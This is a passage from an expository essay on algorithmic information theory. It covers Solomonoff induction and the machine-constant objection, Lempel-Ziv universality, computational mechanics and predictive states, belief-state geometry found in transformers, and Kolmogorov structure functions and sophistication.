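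Leike and Hutter proved that these predictions are limit computable, meaning that some program produces a series of estimates that converges to the right value. They compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, which we can stop whenever we like and take its current answer. That answer will be close to the correct one if the program has run long enough, but we don't know how long that is.

They also proved that no program can approximate the predictions from below, and Sterkenburg later gave a shorter proof. Suppose a program could. Whenever the predictor gave a one a probability above 1/2, the program's estimate would eventually rise above 1/2 too. We could then begin a run of ones and use the program to find a length after which the predictor gives a further one a probability above 1/2. Such a length exists because the predictor converges on an endless run of ones. We put a zero there,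 begin another run of ones, and search again. The resulting sequence is computable and contains infinitely many zeros, and the predictor gives each of them a probability below 1/2. This contradicts its convergence on computable sequences. The argument fails for estimates that can fall as well as rise, because an estimate above 1/2 may later drop below it.

Leike and Hutter regard limit computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal predictor, because an ordinary computer cannot approximate a predictor that lacks it. Solomonoff's rescaled predictor meets this requirement, but a variant that excludes all programs that eventually stop printing does not, at least on some universal machines.

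Sterkenburg doubts that limit computability is enough. Anyone who needs a prediction has to stop the program at some point. If a computable rule determines when, then the program and the rule together are a computable predictor, and Putnam's recipe yields a sequence that it fails to predict. If no computable rule determines when, we have no method we can carry out. Accepting all limit-computable predictors as legitimate methods doesn't help either, because Putnam's argument then shows that no limit-computable predictor is universal for that class.

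### The choice of universal machine

Kolmogorov complexity and M both depend on the universal machine, and the invariance theorem limits by how much. Suppose c bits are enough to make machine U imitate machine V. If we put those bits in front of V's shortest program for a string x, then U prints x. Therefore

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

where K_U and K_V are the complexities on the two machines. The number c is the same for every string. Exchanging the machines gives a similar limit in the other direction, and the larger of the two numbers is the machine constant. For probabilities, the additive constant becomes a factor, so the universal probabilities that the two machines give to a string differ by a factor of at most 2^c.

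For any two given machines, the constant matters less as the data grow. A constant of 1,000 bits is only 0.1% of a million-bit code. But the constant can be as large as we like if we are free to choose the machines, as Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows with an example. Let s be the result of a million fair coin tosses. An ordinary machine almost certainly has no short program for s, so it prints s from random input with a probability of about 2^−1,000,000. Müller's second machine prints s if its input is 0. If its input starts with a 1, it runs the ordinary machine on the rest. This second machine is universal, since it can run any ordinary program with one extra bit of input, yet it prints s from random input with a probability of more than 1/2.

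This machine harms prediction less than it seems to. In a version that prints from left to right, the universal code is never more than one bit longer than the ordinary machine's, and the two make identical predictions as soon as the data depart from s. A machine harms prediction more if it makes useful programs long. For example, a machine could copy its input to its output unless the input starts with 1,000 ones, in which case it would run the rest as an ordinary program. Random input to this machine nearly always produces random output. If the shortest program for an endless run of zeros has 20 bits on an ordinary machine, it has 1,020 bits on this one. After 1,000 zeros in a row, this machine's predictor still gives another zero a probability of about 50%. The probability reaches 75% after 1,020 zeros and 99.95% after 1,030. An ordinary machine's predictor would give a probability near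 100% after a few dozen.

Solomonoff's theorem shows that both predictors converge on any computable source, so the objection about the choice of machine applies mainly to finite data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) replies that this choice matters only for short sequences. However, how long a sequence must be before the choice stops mattering depends on the machine constant. The paper acknowledges that for any short sequence and any continuation, some universal machine will predict that continuation.

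Their remedy is to put all relevant existing knowledge before the new data, in the extreme case all of science. The predictor then has a long sequence to work from even when the new experiment has produced few observations. This would solve the problem with the machine in the example if the earlier data contained enough regularity to show that its long programs were useful. It cannot help with the earliest data, and it guarantees nothing for a machine whose constant exceeds the length of the scientific record.

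Another defence is to make only claims that don't depend on the choice of universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes this as the normal practice in algorithmic information theory, where theorems hold for every universal machine and numerical probabilities are stated only up to a constant factor. This restriction allows the convergence theorem but generally rules out definite predictions from a finite record, because another universal machine would give different ones.

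### The search for a natural machine

Most people would want the theory to exclude machines like Müller's as unnatural, which requires a definition of a natural machine. Rathmanner and Hutter propose to call a machine natural if it doesn't make any intuitively complex string look simple. They also suggest a more formal test, that a natural machine should have a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine. Müller's machine fails this test because an ordinary machine can imitate it only with a program that contains all million bits of s. But the reference machine ought to be natural too, so the definition is circular, as Rathmanner and Hutter admit. They list the issue among the outstanding problems of the field.

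Müller tried to avoid the circle by ranking each machine by how readily the others imitate it. Feeding a universal machine one random bit changes how it will respond to later input, so in effect it becomes another machine. Further random bits, restricted to those that keep the machine universal, produce a random walk through the set of all universal machines. The odd machine is easy to leave, because a single 1 turns it into the ordinary one, but hard to reach, because the ordinary machine has to receive about a million particular bits to imitate it. If the walk had a stationary distribution, each machine's long-run share of the visits would be fixed and could serve as its weight. Averaging over all machines with these weights would then give each string a probability that didn't depend on anyone's choice of machine.

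No stationary distribution exists. Müller proves this by constructing an infinite chain of different universal machines. At the i-th machine, the walk reads i random bits and moves on to the next machine unless all of them are zeros, which has a probability of 2^−i. The probability of never leaving the chain is therefore 1/2 · 3/4 · 7/8 and so on, or about 0.289. A walk that stays on the chain never returns to where it started, so the visits don't settle into fixed shares.

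Some restricted sets of machines do have a stationary distribution, but someone has to choose the set. Müller argues that this arbitrariness is unavoidable, using the example of strings that describe the state of a gas. One physicist may record the particles' positions before their velocities, and another may do the opposite. A computable rule translates between the two formats. If a set of machines has a stationary distribution, so does the set obtained by applying the translation to every machine's output. The same string can have different probabilities under the two sets, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either one.

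Müller concludes from this that every attempt to eliminate the machine constant must fail. The theorem covers only the random walk, while the wider conclusion rests on the argument about renaming. That argument is persuasive against any criterion that treats all computable formats alike. People might still choose a machine by convention, or because it suits the kind of data they have, but that choice would add an assumption that isn't part of Solomonoff's theorem.

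### Two replies that conflict

Defenders of the theory usually answer the machine objection by pointing out that the predictors for different machines converge. They answer the computability objection by pointing out that computers can approximate the predictors. Neth (2023), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that these replies are in tension, because computable approximations do not always converge.

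Putnam's recipe is enough to construct two computable predictors that disagree forever about a sequence, even though a computer program generates it. Let A be any computable predictor, and let z be the sequence that the recipe builds from A. Let B be an equal mixture of A and a model that predicts z with certainty. B is also computable, and its code for any data is at most one bit longer than A's. If the data are z, then after ten bits B gives the correct next bit a probability of more than 99.9%, while A never gives it more than 50%.

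Giving the approximation more computing time as the data accumulate doesn't solve the problem. If a computable schedule sets the time, the whole procedure is another computable predictor, so there is still a sequence it fails to predict. The choice of machine can therefore strongly bias an approximation on short data, with no guarantee that more data will remove the bias.

We can avoid Neth's dilemma by considering only sources whose probabilities for the first n bits a computer can calculate in n² steps. A computable mixture can include all of these sources, although it will need more time than any of them. If the source is in this class, any two such mixtures will almost surely converge to the same predictions. But this approach requires assuming a limit on how much computation the source uses, so the resulting predictor is no longer universal.

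### Whether simplicity does any work

In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2016) restates in Bayesian terms the common argument that Solomonoff's theory mathematically justifies Occam's razor, and finds that it does not. In his analysis, the apparent preference for simplicity is an inductive assumption of effectiveness, roughly that an algorithm could generate the patterns in the data.

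Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter, which attributes the predictor's success to dominance, gives another reason to doubt the simplicity reading. Suppose the machine's random input comes from a biased coin, which gives a one 90% of the time, instead of a fair coin. A program of ten ones then has a probability of 35%, while an equally long program of ten zeros has a probability of one in ten billion. Yet across all universal machines, apart from some that a technical condition excludes, the biased coin yields exactly the same collection of universal probabilities as the fair one. Every member of that collection therefore has one description that favours short programs and another that doesn't.

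There is still a good reason to use the weights 2^−K. Suppose someone prefers other weights, which a program of k bits can calculate. We can use that program to give each model a codeword whose length is about −log₂ of its preferred weight. The model's shortest description is then at most about k bits longer than this codeword, so using 2^−K instead adds at most about k bits to the guaranteed code length, whatever the source. This is again a form of dominance. It makes the simplicity weights a safe choice compared with any computable weighting, but it provides no evidence that simple sources are more common.

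Sterkenburg also argues that it is hardly informative to call a practical method an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor, because any computable method qualifies for some machine. For example, a universal machine could apply Laplace's rule whenever its input starts with a 0, and idle for a trillion steps before doing anything else. An approximation that stops after a billion steps would then consist only of Laplace's rule. Requiring a good approximation to favour simplicity doesn't help, since every predictor favours the data that its own code makes short.

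In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023), Michael Timothy Bennett proposes that a learner choosing a single hypothesis should pick the weakest one that gives the right answers in the known cases, meaning the one that rules out the fewest possibilities elsewhere. If every larger task that contains the known cases is equally likely, a hypothesis that permits more will fit more of those tasks, regardless of its length. In Bennett's experiments with binary arithmetic, the weakest hypotheses generalised at between 1.1 and 5 times the rate of the shortest ones.

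Bennett's result depends on the assumption that all tasks are equally likely. Someone who believes in Occam's razor will reject this, arguing that regular tasks are far more common than irregular ones. The result doesn't contradict Solomonoff's theorem, because the universal predictor keeps every hypothesis that fits the data, including weak ones. It counts against the stronger idea that the shortest hypothesis is generally the best guide to new cases, and it applies to finite data, where Solomonoff's theorem is least informative.

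### The theory as an ideal to approach

In 1997, Solomonoff described algorithmic probability as a kind of gold standard for inductive systems, even though it is incomputable. Rathmanner and Hutter, who quote the remark, compare the theory to perfect play in chess. Searching every possible continuation would find the best move, but there are more possible games than atoms in the universe, so no foreseeable computer could finish the search. Programs that searched only some continuations and judged positions by rules of thumb still improved until Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Chemists also rely on approximations, because they cannot apply quantum electrodynamics exactly to most molecules. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that because practical work always uses feasible approximations, it may matter little whether the ideal is infeasible or strictly incomputable. Solomonoff was blunter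 in a 2009 abstract, reprinted in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, where he wrote that incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction".

Dominance gives this defence some mathematical support. If a compressor's predictor takes 800,000 bits to describe, the compressor can't beat the universal code by more than 800,000 bits on any file, regardless of size or source. This guarantee holds for finite data, but the bound depends on the choice of universal machine, because a different machine may need more bits to describe the same predictor.

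The ideal also has workable variants. Leonid Levin's version of Kolmogorov complexity adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so each doubling of the time adds one bit. This makes the quantity computable, because a program that runs too long can no longer have the lowest total. Another variant is context tree weighting, a compression method from 1995 that Rathmanner and Hutter regard as a very efficient approximation of M. Its models are trees that determine the probability of the next bit from the last few bits. There are 677 such trees that look back at most four bits, and about 210 billion that look back at most six. The method computes the weighted average over all of them exactly, giving simpler trees more weight, and does this efficiently by updating a single tree.

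Rathmanner and Hutter concede that the universal predictor's optimality may appear only in the long run, and that other methods may do better on short sequences or specific problems. Sterkenburg objects that the ideal offers little help in choosing between approximations. Everyone who approximates perfect play in chess is approximating the same thing, because the rules fix the best result a player can force from any position. Solomonoff's theory instead has a different ideal predictor for each universal machine, and the convergence theorem supports them all equally. In Sterkenburg's view, the advice to approximate universality amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible, and a designer would do better to think about which inductive bias suits the data.

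Context tree weighting supports both sides. It averages over an enormous class of models instead of picking one, as Solomonoff induction does, and it compresses very well. But its designers had to assume that recent symbols best predict the next one, which does not follow from the convergence theorem.

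## What an optimal predictor has to keep track of

Context tree weighting works well when the last few symbols largely determine the odds of the next one. Some very simple sources don't behave that way. A standard example is the even process, a random sequence of 0s and 1s in which every run of 1s has an even length.

A machine with two states can produce it. In the first state, the machine flips a fair coin. On heads it prints a 0 and stays, and on tails it prints a 1 and moves to the second state. In the second state it always prints a 1 and returns to the first. Someone who knows the current state needs one bit to encode the next symbol in the first state and none in the second. The machine spends two-thirds of its time in the first state, so the entropy rate, the average number of unpredictable bits per symbol, is 2/3, as *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) calculates.

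A predictor can work out the machine's state from the printed symbols. The machine is in the first state when the number of 1s since the last 0 is even (including zero, right after a 0) and in the second when it is odd. The predictor therefore only has to remember whether that number is odd or even.

A predictor that uses only the previous symbol can't determine this. After a 0, the next symbol is a coin flip and takes one bit. After a 1, the machine is equally likely to be in either state, so the chance of a 0 is 1/4 and the average code length is 0.811 bits. One symbol in three is a 0, so the overall average is 0.874 bits per symbol.

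| What the predictor uses | Bits per symbol |
|---|---|
| Overall frequencies of 0 and 1 | 0.918 |
| The previous symbol | 0.874 |
| The previous two symbols | 0.792 |
| The previous ten symbols | 0.675 |
| Whether the run of 1s is odd or even | 0.667 |

A window of ten symbols fails when all ten are 1s, because the run may have started at any earlier point. Every two extra symbols halve the waste, but no finite window eliminates it. *Exact Complexity* (2013) derives the full convergence curve. The ten-symbol predictor also needs a separate probability for each of the 232 windows that can occur, while the two-state predictor needs only two.

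### Predictive states

James Crutchfield and Karl Young generalised this idea in 1989, in a theory they called computational mechanics. They put two pasts in the same class if both give the same probabilities for every possible future. Each class is a predictive state, which Crutchfield calls a "causal state", in a weak sense of "causal" that requires only regular succession. The even process has two predictive states, if we ignore an endless run of 1s, which has probability zero.

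Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that predictive states predict the future as well as the whole past does, that no equally good summary is smaller, and that any equally good summary of the same size is the same one with different labels. They measure size by the entropy of the states, which they call the statistical complexity of the process. For the even process, whose two states have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, the statistical complexity is 0.918 bits. This happens to equal the first entry in the table, but it measures memory, not code length.

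The proof relies on the fact that a mixture of different distributions has higher entropy than its parts have on average. Suppose a predictor sorts pasts into classes of its own and predicts from the class alone. If one class contains pasts from two predictive states, the predictor has to use a mixture of their distributions. The one-symbol predictor does this because it puts every past that ends in a 1 into the same class. The true chance of a 0 is 1/2 in half of these cases and zero in the other half, so a predictor that distinguished them would need 0.5 bits on average. The one-symbol predictor uses the mixed chance of 1/4 and needs 0.811 bits.

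A predictor that loses no predictive information can't put pasts from different predictive states in the same class, except for pasts of probability zero. The class is therefore enough to determine the state. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* concludes that any other optimal predictor is "really a disguised version of the causal states".

This is the strongest proved version of the claim that good prediction requires a model. It covers any mechanism that predicts from its memory without loss, whatever its design. Shalizi and Crutchfield assume that the source is stationary, meaning its statistics don't change over time, and that we know the exact probabilities of blocks of every length.

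Their theorem also concerns futures of all lengths. A predictor that only had to forecast the next five symbols, once, could merge two states whose predictions differ only from the sixth symbol onwards. A predictor that has to keep predicting from its own memory can't merge them, because the lost distinction will eventually affect a prediction. But a system that can reread the whole past at every step doesn't have to store the state, since it can work out each prediction from that past.

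### A universal code without a model of the source

A predictor that only has to be optimal in the long run doesn't need the right states. The best-known example is a compression method that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in the late 1970s. *A Self-contained Analysis of the Lempel-Ziv Compression Algorithm* (Sudan and Xiang, 2019) studies a version in which the encoder cuts the data into phrases, each the shortest string that isn't already in a table of earlier phrases, and adds each new phrase to the table.

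The encoder cuts 01101111001, a stretch of the even process, into the phrases 0, 1, 10, 11, 110 and 01. Each phrase is an earlier phrase, possibly the empty one, plus one more symbol, so the encoder can send 110 as "phrase 4, then a 0" and 01 as "phrase 1, then a 1". The decoder builds the same table of phrases as it goes along, so the encoder doesn't have to send it. Neither the encoder nor the decoder contains anything about odd and even runs.

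For every stationary ergodic source, the number of bits per symbol converges to the entropy rate. A source is ergodic if a single long sequence almost certainly shows all of its long-run frequencies. *Lossless Data Compression at Finite Blocklengths* (2012) proves that no code can beat the entropy rate in the limit, even one designed with full knowledge of the source.

Sudan and Xiang prove that Lempel–Ziv coding converges to the entropy rate for hidden Markov models, machines that move at random between hidden states and print symbols as they go. They start with a code designed with knowledge of the source, which cuts the data into long blocks and gives common blocks short codewords. With long enough blocks, this code comes as close to the entropy rate as we like using only finite memory. They then show that Lempel–Ziv coding eventually does as well as any compressor with finite memory.

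The second step is a counting argument. Suppose the table contains c distinct phrases and a rival compressor has s internal states. If two phrases take the rival from the same starting state to the same final state, they must produce different outputs, or the decoder couldn't distinguish them. There are only s² pairs of starting and final states, and few short outputs, so the rival needs about log₂(c/s²) bits per phrase. Lempel–Ziv coding needs about log₂ c bits to identify the earlier phrase and one more for the extra binary symbol. The difference per phrase is roughly constant. Since only 2^k binary strings have length k, the phrases must get longer as the table grows, so the difference per symbol shrinks to zero.

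### The cost of not knowing the states

The example also shows where the method wastes bits. The last phrase, 01, ends after a single 1, so the next symbol is certain to be another 1. But the encoder starts each phrase from scratch, and its numbering still leaves room for phrases that begin with a 0. *Weakly Convergent Nonparametric Forecasting of Stationary Time Series* (2008) points out that Lempel–Ziv coding defines a sequential predictor whose predictions get worse whenever a phrase ends. This doesn't conflict with Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorem, because the theorem applies only to predictors that lose nothing, and Lempel–Ziv coding keeps losing bits, though less and less often.

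The excess per symbol shrinks very slowly because the loss per phrase is roughly constant and phrase length grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. *Quantifying hidden order out of equilibrium* (2017) gives the general rate as about 1/log n for n symbols. At that rate, we have to square the amount of data to halve the excess. A code that wasted 10% on a million symbols would still waste about 5% on a trillion. A prequential code that starts with the two-state machine and learns only the bias of its coin wastes about ten bits in total on a million symbols.

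Lempel-Ziv is slow to exploit even complete regularity. It cuts a million 1s into 1, 11, 111 and so on, producing about 1,414 phrases that take roughly 14,000 bits to encode. Laplace's rule encodes the same data in 20 bits. Lempel-Ziv's rate still improves faster on this data than on noisy data. *Lempel-Ziv Parsing with Match-Length-Dependent Windows* (2026) studies variants that search only a limited stretch of earlier data, and proves that they too are universal for stationary ergodic sources as that stretch grows. For repetitive data, the rate can fall as a power of the stretch's length. For noisy data, the excess over the entropy rate often falls only as a power of one over the logarithm of that length.

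No other code can promise a definite speed for all these sources. *Coding on countably infinite alphabets* (2008) cites Paul Shields's 1993 proof that stationary ergodic sources have no useful common rate of convergence, even with a finite alphabet. Nor can any predictor guarantee that its individual probabilities will converge to the true ones on every such source, as David Bailey and Boris Ryabko proved. (Solomonoff's predictor does converge on computable sources, but this class also includes uncomputable ones.)

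We therefore can't infer from a code's success in the limit that it contains a model of the source. A phrase table eventually compresses optimally too, as does a series of ever longer windows. The right states matter because a predictor that uses them needs less data. For the even process, it can predict nearly optimally after a few hundred symbols, while a general-purpose code is still filling its table. The argument from compression to structure has to be about finite data and how much using the structure shortens the code.

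### Belief states in trained networks

Neural networks have limited data and limited memory, so they might benefit from something like predictive states. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for such states in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained small transformers to predict the output of hidden Markov models, for which they could calculate what an optimal predictor would keep track of at each point.

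A source called Mess3 has three hidden states and prints the letters A, B and C. At each step it has a 90% chance of staying in its current state, and each state prints a different one of the letters about 77% of the time. An observer can never be certain of the state, so the best approach is to keep a probability for each state and update all three by Bayes' rule after every letter. These probabilities make up the observer's belief state. At first, each state has a probability of 33%. An A raises the first state's probability to 85%, and a second A raises it to 97%. If the second letter is a B instead, the three probabilities become 36%, 59% and 5%.

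Each belief state corresponds to a point in a triangle, with certainty about one hidden state at each corner. The points an observer can reach form a fractal, with ever smaller copies of the same pattern. There are infinitely many of these points, so predicting Mess3 takes far more states than generating it.

The transformer had four layers, represented each position by 64 numbers, and could read ten letters at a time. After training it, Shai and colleagues fitted a linear formula that converts the 64 numbers in its last layer into the three probabilities. The fractal appeared, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of around two percentage points. When they fitted the formula to only 20% of the inputs, the fractal also appeared in the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

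Mess3 is a weak test in one respect, because its belief states are a linear function of the probabilities for the next letter, which the network has to calculate anyway. RRXOR, another source, avoids this problem by producing two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. A predictor has to remember the first bit while the second is still unpredictable, so many of the 36 belief states give the same odds for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations of these states were explained much better by the distances between the belief states (95% of the variation) than by the distances between next-bit probabilities (31%). The pattern was spread over all four layers, and no single layer contained it.

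A network can predict optimally without arranging its belief states in this way. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand, which predicts RRXOR perfectly without a linear layout of belief states. So the layout is a result that training tends to produce. The 2024 experiments also didn't test whether the networks used the layout to make their predictions.

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examined how transformers produce the pattern. Bayes' rule processes a sequence one symbol at a time, whereas a transformer's attention combines information from all earlier positions at once. The paper found that on Mess3, attention adds up separate corrections from the earlier symbols, giving less weight to more distant ones. This produces a different fractal, which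 the next part of the network converts into the correct one.

Other experiments suggest training favours compact representations even when they lose information. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five independent sources so that each symbol encoded the outputs of all five. Tracking every combination of hidden states jointly takes 242 dimensions, but tracking the five sources separately takes 10. The trained network needed 11 dimensions to cover 95% of the variation in its internal activity. The researchers then replaced some symbols with random ones, so separate tracking was no longer optimal. The networks still settled on about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. At higher noise levels, they later used more dimensions and recovered some of the lost accuracy.

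All these networks had trained on the sources they were predicting. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available language models, without further training, prompts of 20,000 letters generated by hidden Markov models. They used 40 of these sources, 30 of them designed for the study. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, a linear formula could recover the belief states, and its best fits accounted for 83% to 99% of their variation.

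Balcells and colleagues also changed the models' internal activity to match a different belief state. The predictions shifted towards those the new belief state implied, but inserting a random belief state did not shift them towards the same target. This is evidence, though not conclusive, that the models use the information in belief states. A belief state includes the odds for the next symbol, and that part alone might have caused the shift. The researchers had also selected sources with low entropy and distinctive patterns of belief states.

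Natural language is harder to test, because nobody knows its hidden states. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used a hidden variable they chose to steer a language model as it wrote ordinary text. Transformers trained on this text represented beliefs about the variable. The ring-shaped pattern the researchers expected for the variable's own values was not the dominant one, possibly because those values also play other roles in the text.

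### Different machines behind the same data

A predictive state is a class of pasts, and it need not correspond to any physical state of the source. Suppose the machine that produces the even process contains a red wheel and a blue wheel. Whenever the coin lands tails, the machine picks one of the wheels at random to print the second 1. This machine has three states, but it gives every sequence the same probability as the two-state machine. Models that agree in this way are called observationally equivalent.

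An optimal predictor doesn't need to track the colour of the wheel, because both wheels give the same probabilities for future output. The three-state machine still has two predictive states, and no amount of output would reveal which wheel turned. Shai, Marzen and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same process, but they expect transformers to represent beliefs about the states of a minimal one. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) likewise says that belief states match the unique minimal predictive machine unless the model of the source contains redundant parts.

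A source can also have fewer hidden states than predictive states. Mess3, for example, has three hidden states but infinitely many predictive ones. We therefore can't infer from the predictive states how many parts the source has or which parts cause which.

*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) describes training transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, on data from a source called the Bloch Walk, which produces sequences built from four symbols. No hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate these sequences, but a single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory, can. After training, both types of network represented the states of the qubit. The similarities between pairs of states in the networks matched the theoretical ones with an R² of at least 0.99, while a classical approximation based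 on the last three symbols fitted poorly. Networks with random weights showed no such pattern.

The networks ran on ordinary computers, and the data need not have come from a qubit. A program that multiplies small matrices can calculate the probabilities and generate the same sequences, up to rounding error. The qubit gives a compact description of how the past affects the future, and a network that learns this description can predict data from either source equally well.

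## Whether the shortest description separates structure from noise

The theory of predictive states assumes that we know a source's probabilities. Kolmogorov complexity requires only a single string, and it is the length of the shortest program that produces that string. A million fair coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, close to the maximum for that length, yet there is nothing in them to understand. There is nothing to understand in a million zeros either, but their complexity is only a few dozen bits. The complexity of a million bits of English prose is somewhere in between. We can't tell from the length of the shortest program how many of its bits describe regularities and how many specify noise.

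### A set, then a position in it

Kolmogorov proposed a way to divide the two in a 1974 talk in Tallinn, though he published only a few lines about it. His models are finite sets of strings. To describe a string x, we first describe a set S that contains x, then give x's position in a list of the set's members. The first part takes K(S) bits, the length of the shortest program that lists the whole set and halts. The second takes log₂ |S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. Kolmogorov's structure function gives the shortest possible second part when the first may use at most α bits:

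h(α) = min { log₂ |S| : S contains x and K(S) ≤ α }.

The two parts together form a program for x, so their total length can't be less than K(x) by more than a constant. If the total equals K(x), again up to a constant, S is an algorithmic sufficient statistic for x. The simplest such set is the minimal sufficient statistic. On this proposal, its description contains the structure in x, and x's position in the list is noise.

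*Algorithmic information theory* (2008) illustrates the idea with coin flips. For a typical string of 1,000 flips with 900 heads, and leaving out constants and the bits for the length, some of the possible sets are:

| Set that contains the string | Bits for the set | Bits for the position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 1,000 flips | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Strings with at least 876 heads | 3 | 536.3 | 539.3 |
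| Strings with exactly 900 heads | 10 | 464.4 | 474.4 |
| One of 1,024 equal parts of the previous set | 20 | 454.4 | 474.4 |
| Only the string itself | 474.4 | 0 | 474.4 |

The first few bits of the model shorten the position a great deal, because each one rules out far more than half of the remaining strings. After ten bits, each further bit shortens the position by exactly one bit. The last two sets are also sufficient statistics, but their extra bits only copy noise into the model. The minimal sufficient statistic is the set of strings with exactly 900 heads, so the string contains about ten bits of structure.

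We can model a string of 1,000 alternating ones and zeros with the set that contains only that string. A short loop and the number of repeats describe this set in a few dozen bits, and the string's position in the set takes no more bits. The whole description therefore counts as structure, though it is very short. If we use programs as models instead, the model could be a small program that prints copies of "10" and receives the number of copies as input. That number would then count as noise, so even for this string the line between structure and noise depends slightly on the kind of model.

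### What "best-fitting" means

Vereshchagin and Vitányi (2004), in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, ask whether the set with the shortest two-part code is also the one that fits the data best. They measure fit by the randomness deficiency,

δ(x|S) = log₂ |S| − K(x|S),

where K(x|S) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it receives S as input. If the deficiency is near zero, x is a typical member of S, and it has every simple property that nearly all the members share. A run of 900 heads followed by 100 tails also belongs to the set with exactly 900 heads, but a very short program can pick it out, so its deficiency is well over 400 bits.

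Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that among all sets that contain a string and are up to a given complexity, the one with the shortest two-part code has nearly the lowest randomness deficiency. The error is logarithmic in the string's length. The result holds for every string, not just with high probability.

Data can be typical of a model that does not give the shortest two-part code. For example, the data might be a random 1,000-bit string, and the model the set of all 1,000-bit strings except one unrelated random string. The data are typical of this set, but describing the set takes about 1,000 bits, because the description has to identify the missing string. Picking out the data from the set takes about 1,000 more, so the two-part code is about twice as long as necessary. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, explain why such a model can always be improved. If its description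 contains many bits unrelated to the data, the data must also belong to a huge number of other sets of the same size and complexity. Relatively few strings can belong to so many sets, and grouping those strings together gives a simpler model that fits just as well.

The theorem matters because no program can compute the deficiency. For a given set, a program can approximate it from below but can't confirm that it is small, and no program can steadily approximate the lowest deficiency at a given complexity from either side. The two-part code is easier to minimize, because running all programs side by side finds shorter and shorter descriptions. This search eventually finds the shortest one, although we can't tell when it has.

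The best model in this sense also predicts well. A set S yields a predictor that uses only the members matching the bits so far and gives each possible next bit a probability equal to the share of those members that continue with it. Its total log loss on any member of S is exactly log₂ |S|, so the smallest set at a given complexity yields nearly the best predictor at that complexity.

The best-fitting model need not be the true source. If 100,000 flips of a fair coin all came up zeros, a method that identified a fair coin would be right about the cause, but Vereshchagin and Vitányi would still call it a bad method. Their theorem holds even if the true source is not among the models, so it supports choosing models by code length but can't show that the chosen model describes what produced the data.

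### Sophistication and logical depth

In 1988, Moshe Koppel introduced the term "sophistication" for the amount of structure in a string. His models are total programs, which halt on every input. The sophistication of a string x is the length of the shortest total program that can print x from some input, provided that the program and input together are at most c bits longer than the shortest description of x. If programs that sometimes run forever were allowed, a universal machine could serve as the model for every string, and no string would have more than a constant amount of structure.

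The result can depend heavily on the slack c. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) describes strings that are slightly compressible but have no sufficient statistic simpler than themselves. Suppose such a string has a million bits and a complexity of 999,000. With a slack of 500 bits, its sophistication is about 999,000. With a slack of 2,000, the set of all million-bit strings qualifies as a model, so the sophistication drops almost to zero. Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow addressed this in 2009 with coarse sophistication. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) explains that this measure turns the slack into a penalty. It minimises the sum of the model's length and the two-part code's excess over the string's complexity. For this string, the minimum is about 1,000 bits.

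Charles Bennett's logical depth measures computing time instead of program length, to capture the work that went into an object. A table of the moon's positions for a hundred years contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting conditions, but it saves its owner the calculation. The depth of a string is the shortest time in which a program can print it, counting only programs that are themselves nearly incompressible. For random data, a program that quotes the string counts, so the depth is low. A run of zeros is also shallow, because a short loop prints it quickly. A program that quotes a million digits of π is fast but highly compressible, so it doesn't count. The programs that do count have to calculate the digits.

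Vereshchagin and Shen present a theorem that connects how well simple models fit a string with how fast short programs can print it. Let B(i) be the largest number that a program of at most i bits can print. This function grows faster than any computable one. If we measure time on this scale, the trade-off between a string's program length and running time follows the same curve as the trade-off between the complexity and fit of its models, up to logarithmic terms. Roughly, if a string's simplest sufficient statistic takes 1,000 bits to describe, then no program close to the shortest in length can print the string in fewer than about B(1,000) steps.

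No physical process could run for that long. Even a fairly short program can print a number larger than the total number of steps that all computers on Earth will ever perform. The digits of π, which Bennett considered deep, are shallow on this scale. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* makes a similar point about two fluids mixing. The patterns look intricate, but a short program with unlimited computation could reproduce them from suitable random starting data. Sophistication would then count almost everything in them as noise.

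### The objection that the line moves

In *Two Problems for Sophistication*, Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015) argue that it may be impossible to measure structure objectively. In their slides, *The problem of Sophistication*, they require that switching to another universal machine change any such measure by at most a constant, as is true of Kolmogorov complexity. Otherwise, they argue, the measure isn't a property of the data.

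Several published proposals fail this test because they take the model to be the first part of the shortest program, which tells a universal machine which other machine to imitate. A universal machine can encode that choice very inefficiently. Bloem and colleagues describe one that identifies machine number i by a run of 2^i zeros, so specifying a machine that normally takes 400 bits would need more storage than the observable universe provides. Kolmogorov complexity hardly changes, because the shortest program can first select a more efficient universal machine and then give it ordinary instructions. The first part of the program would then describe that more efficient machine and contain nothing about the data.

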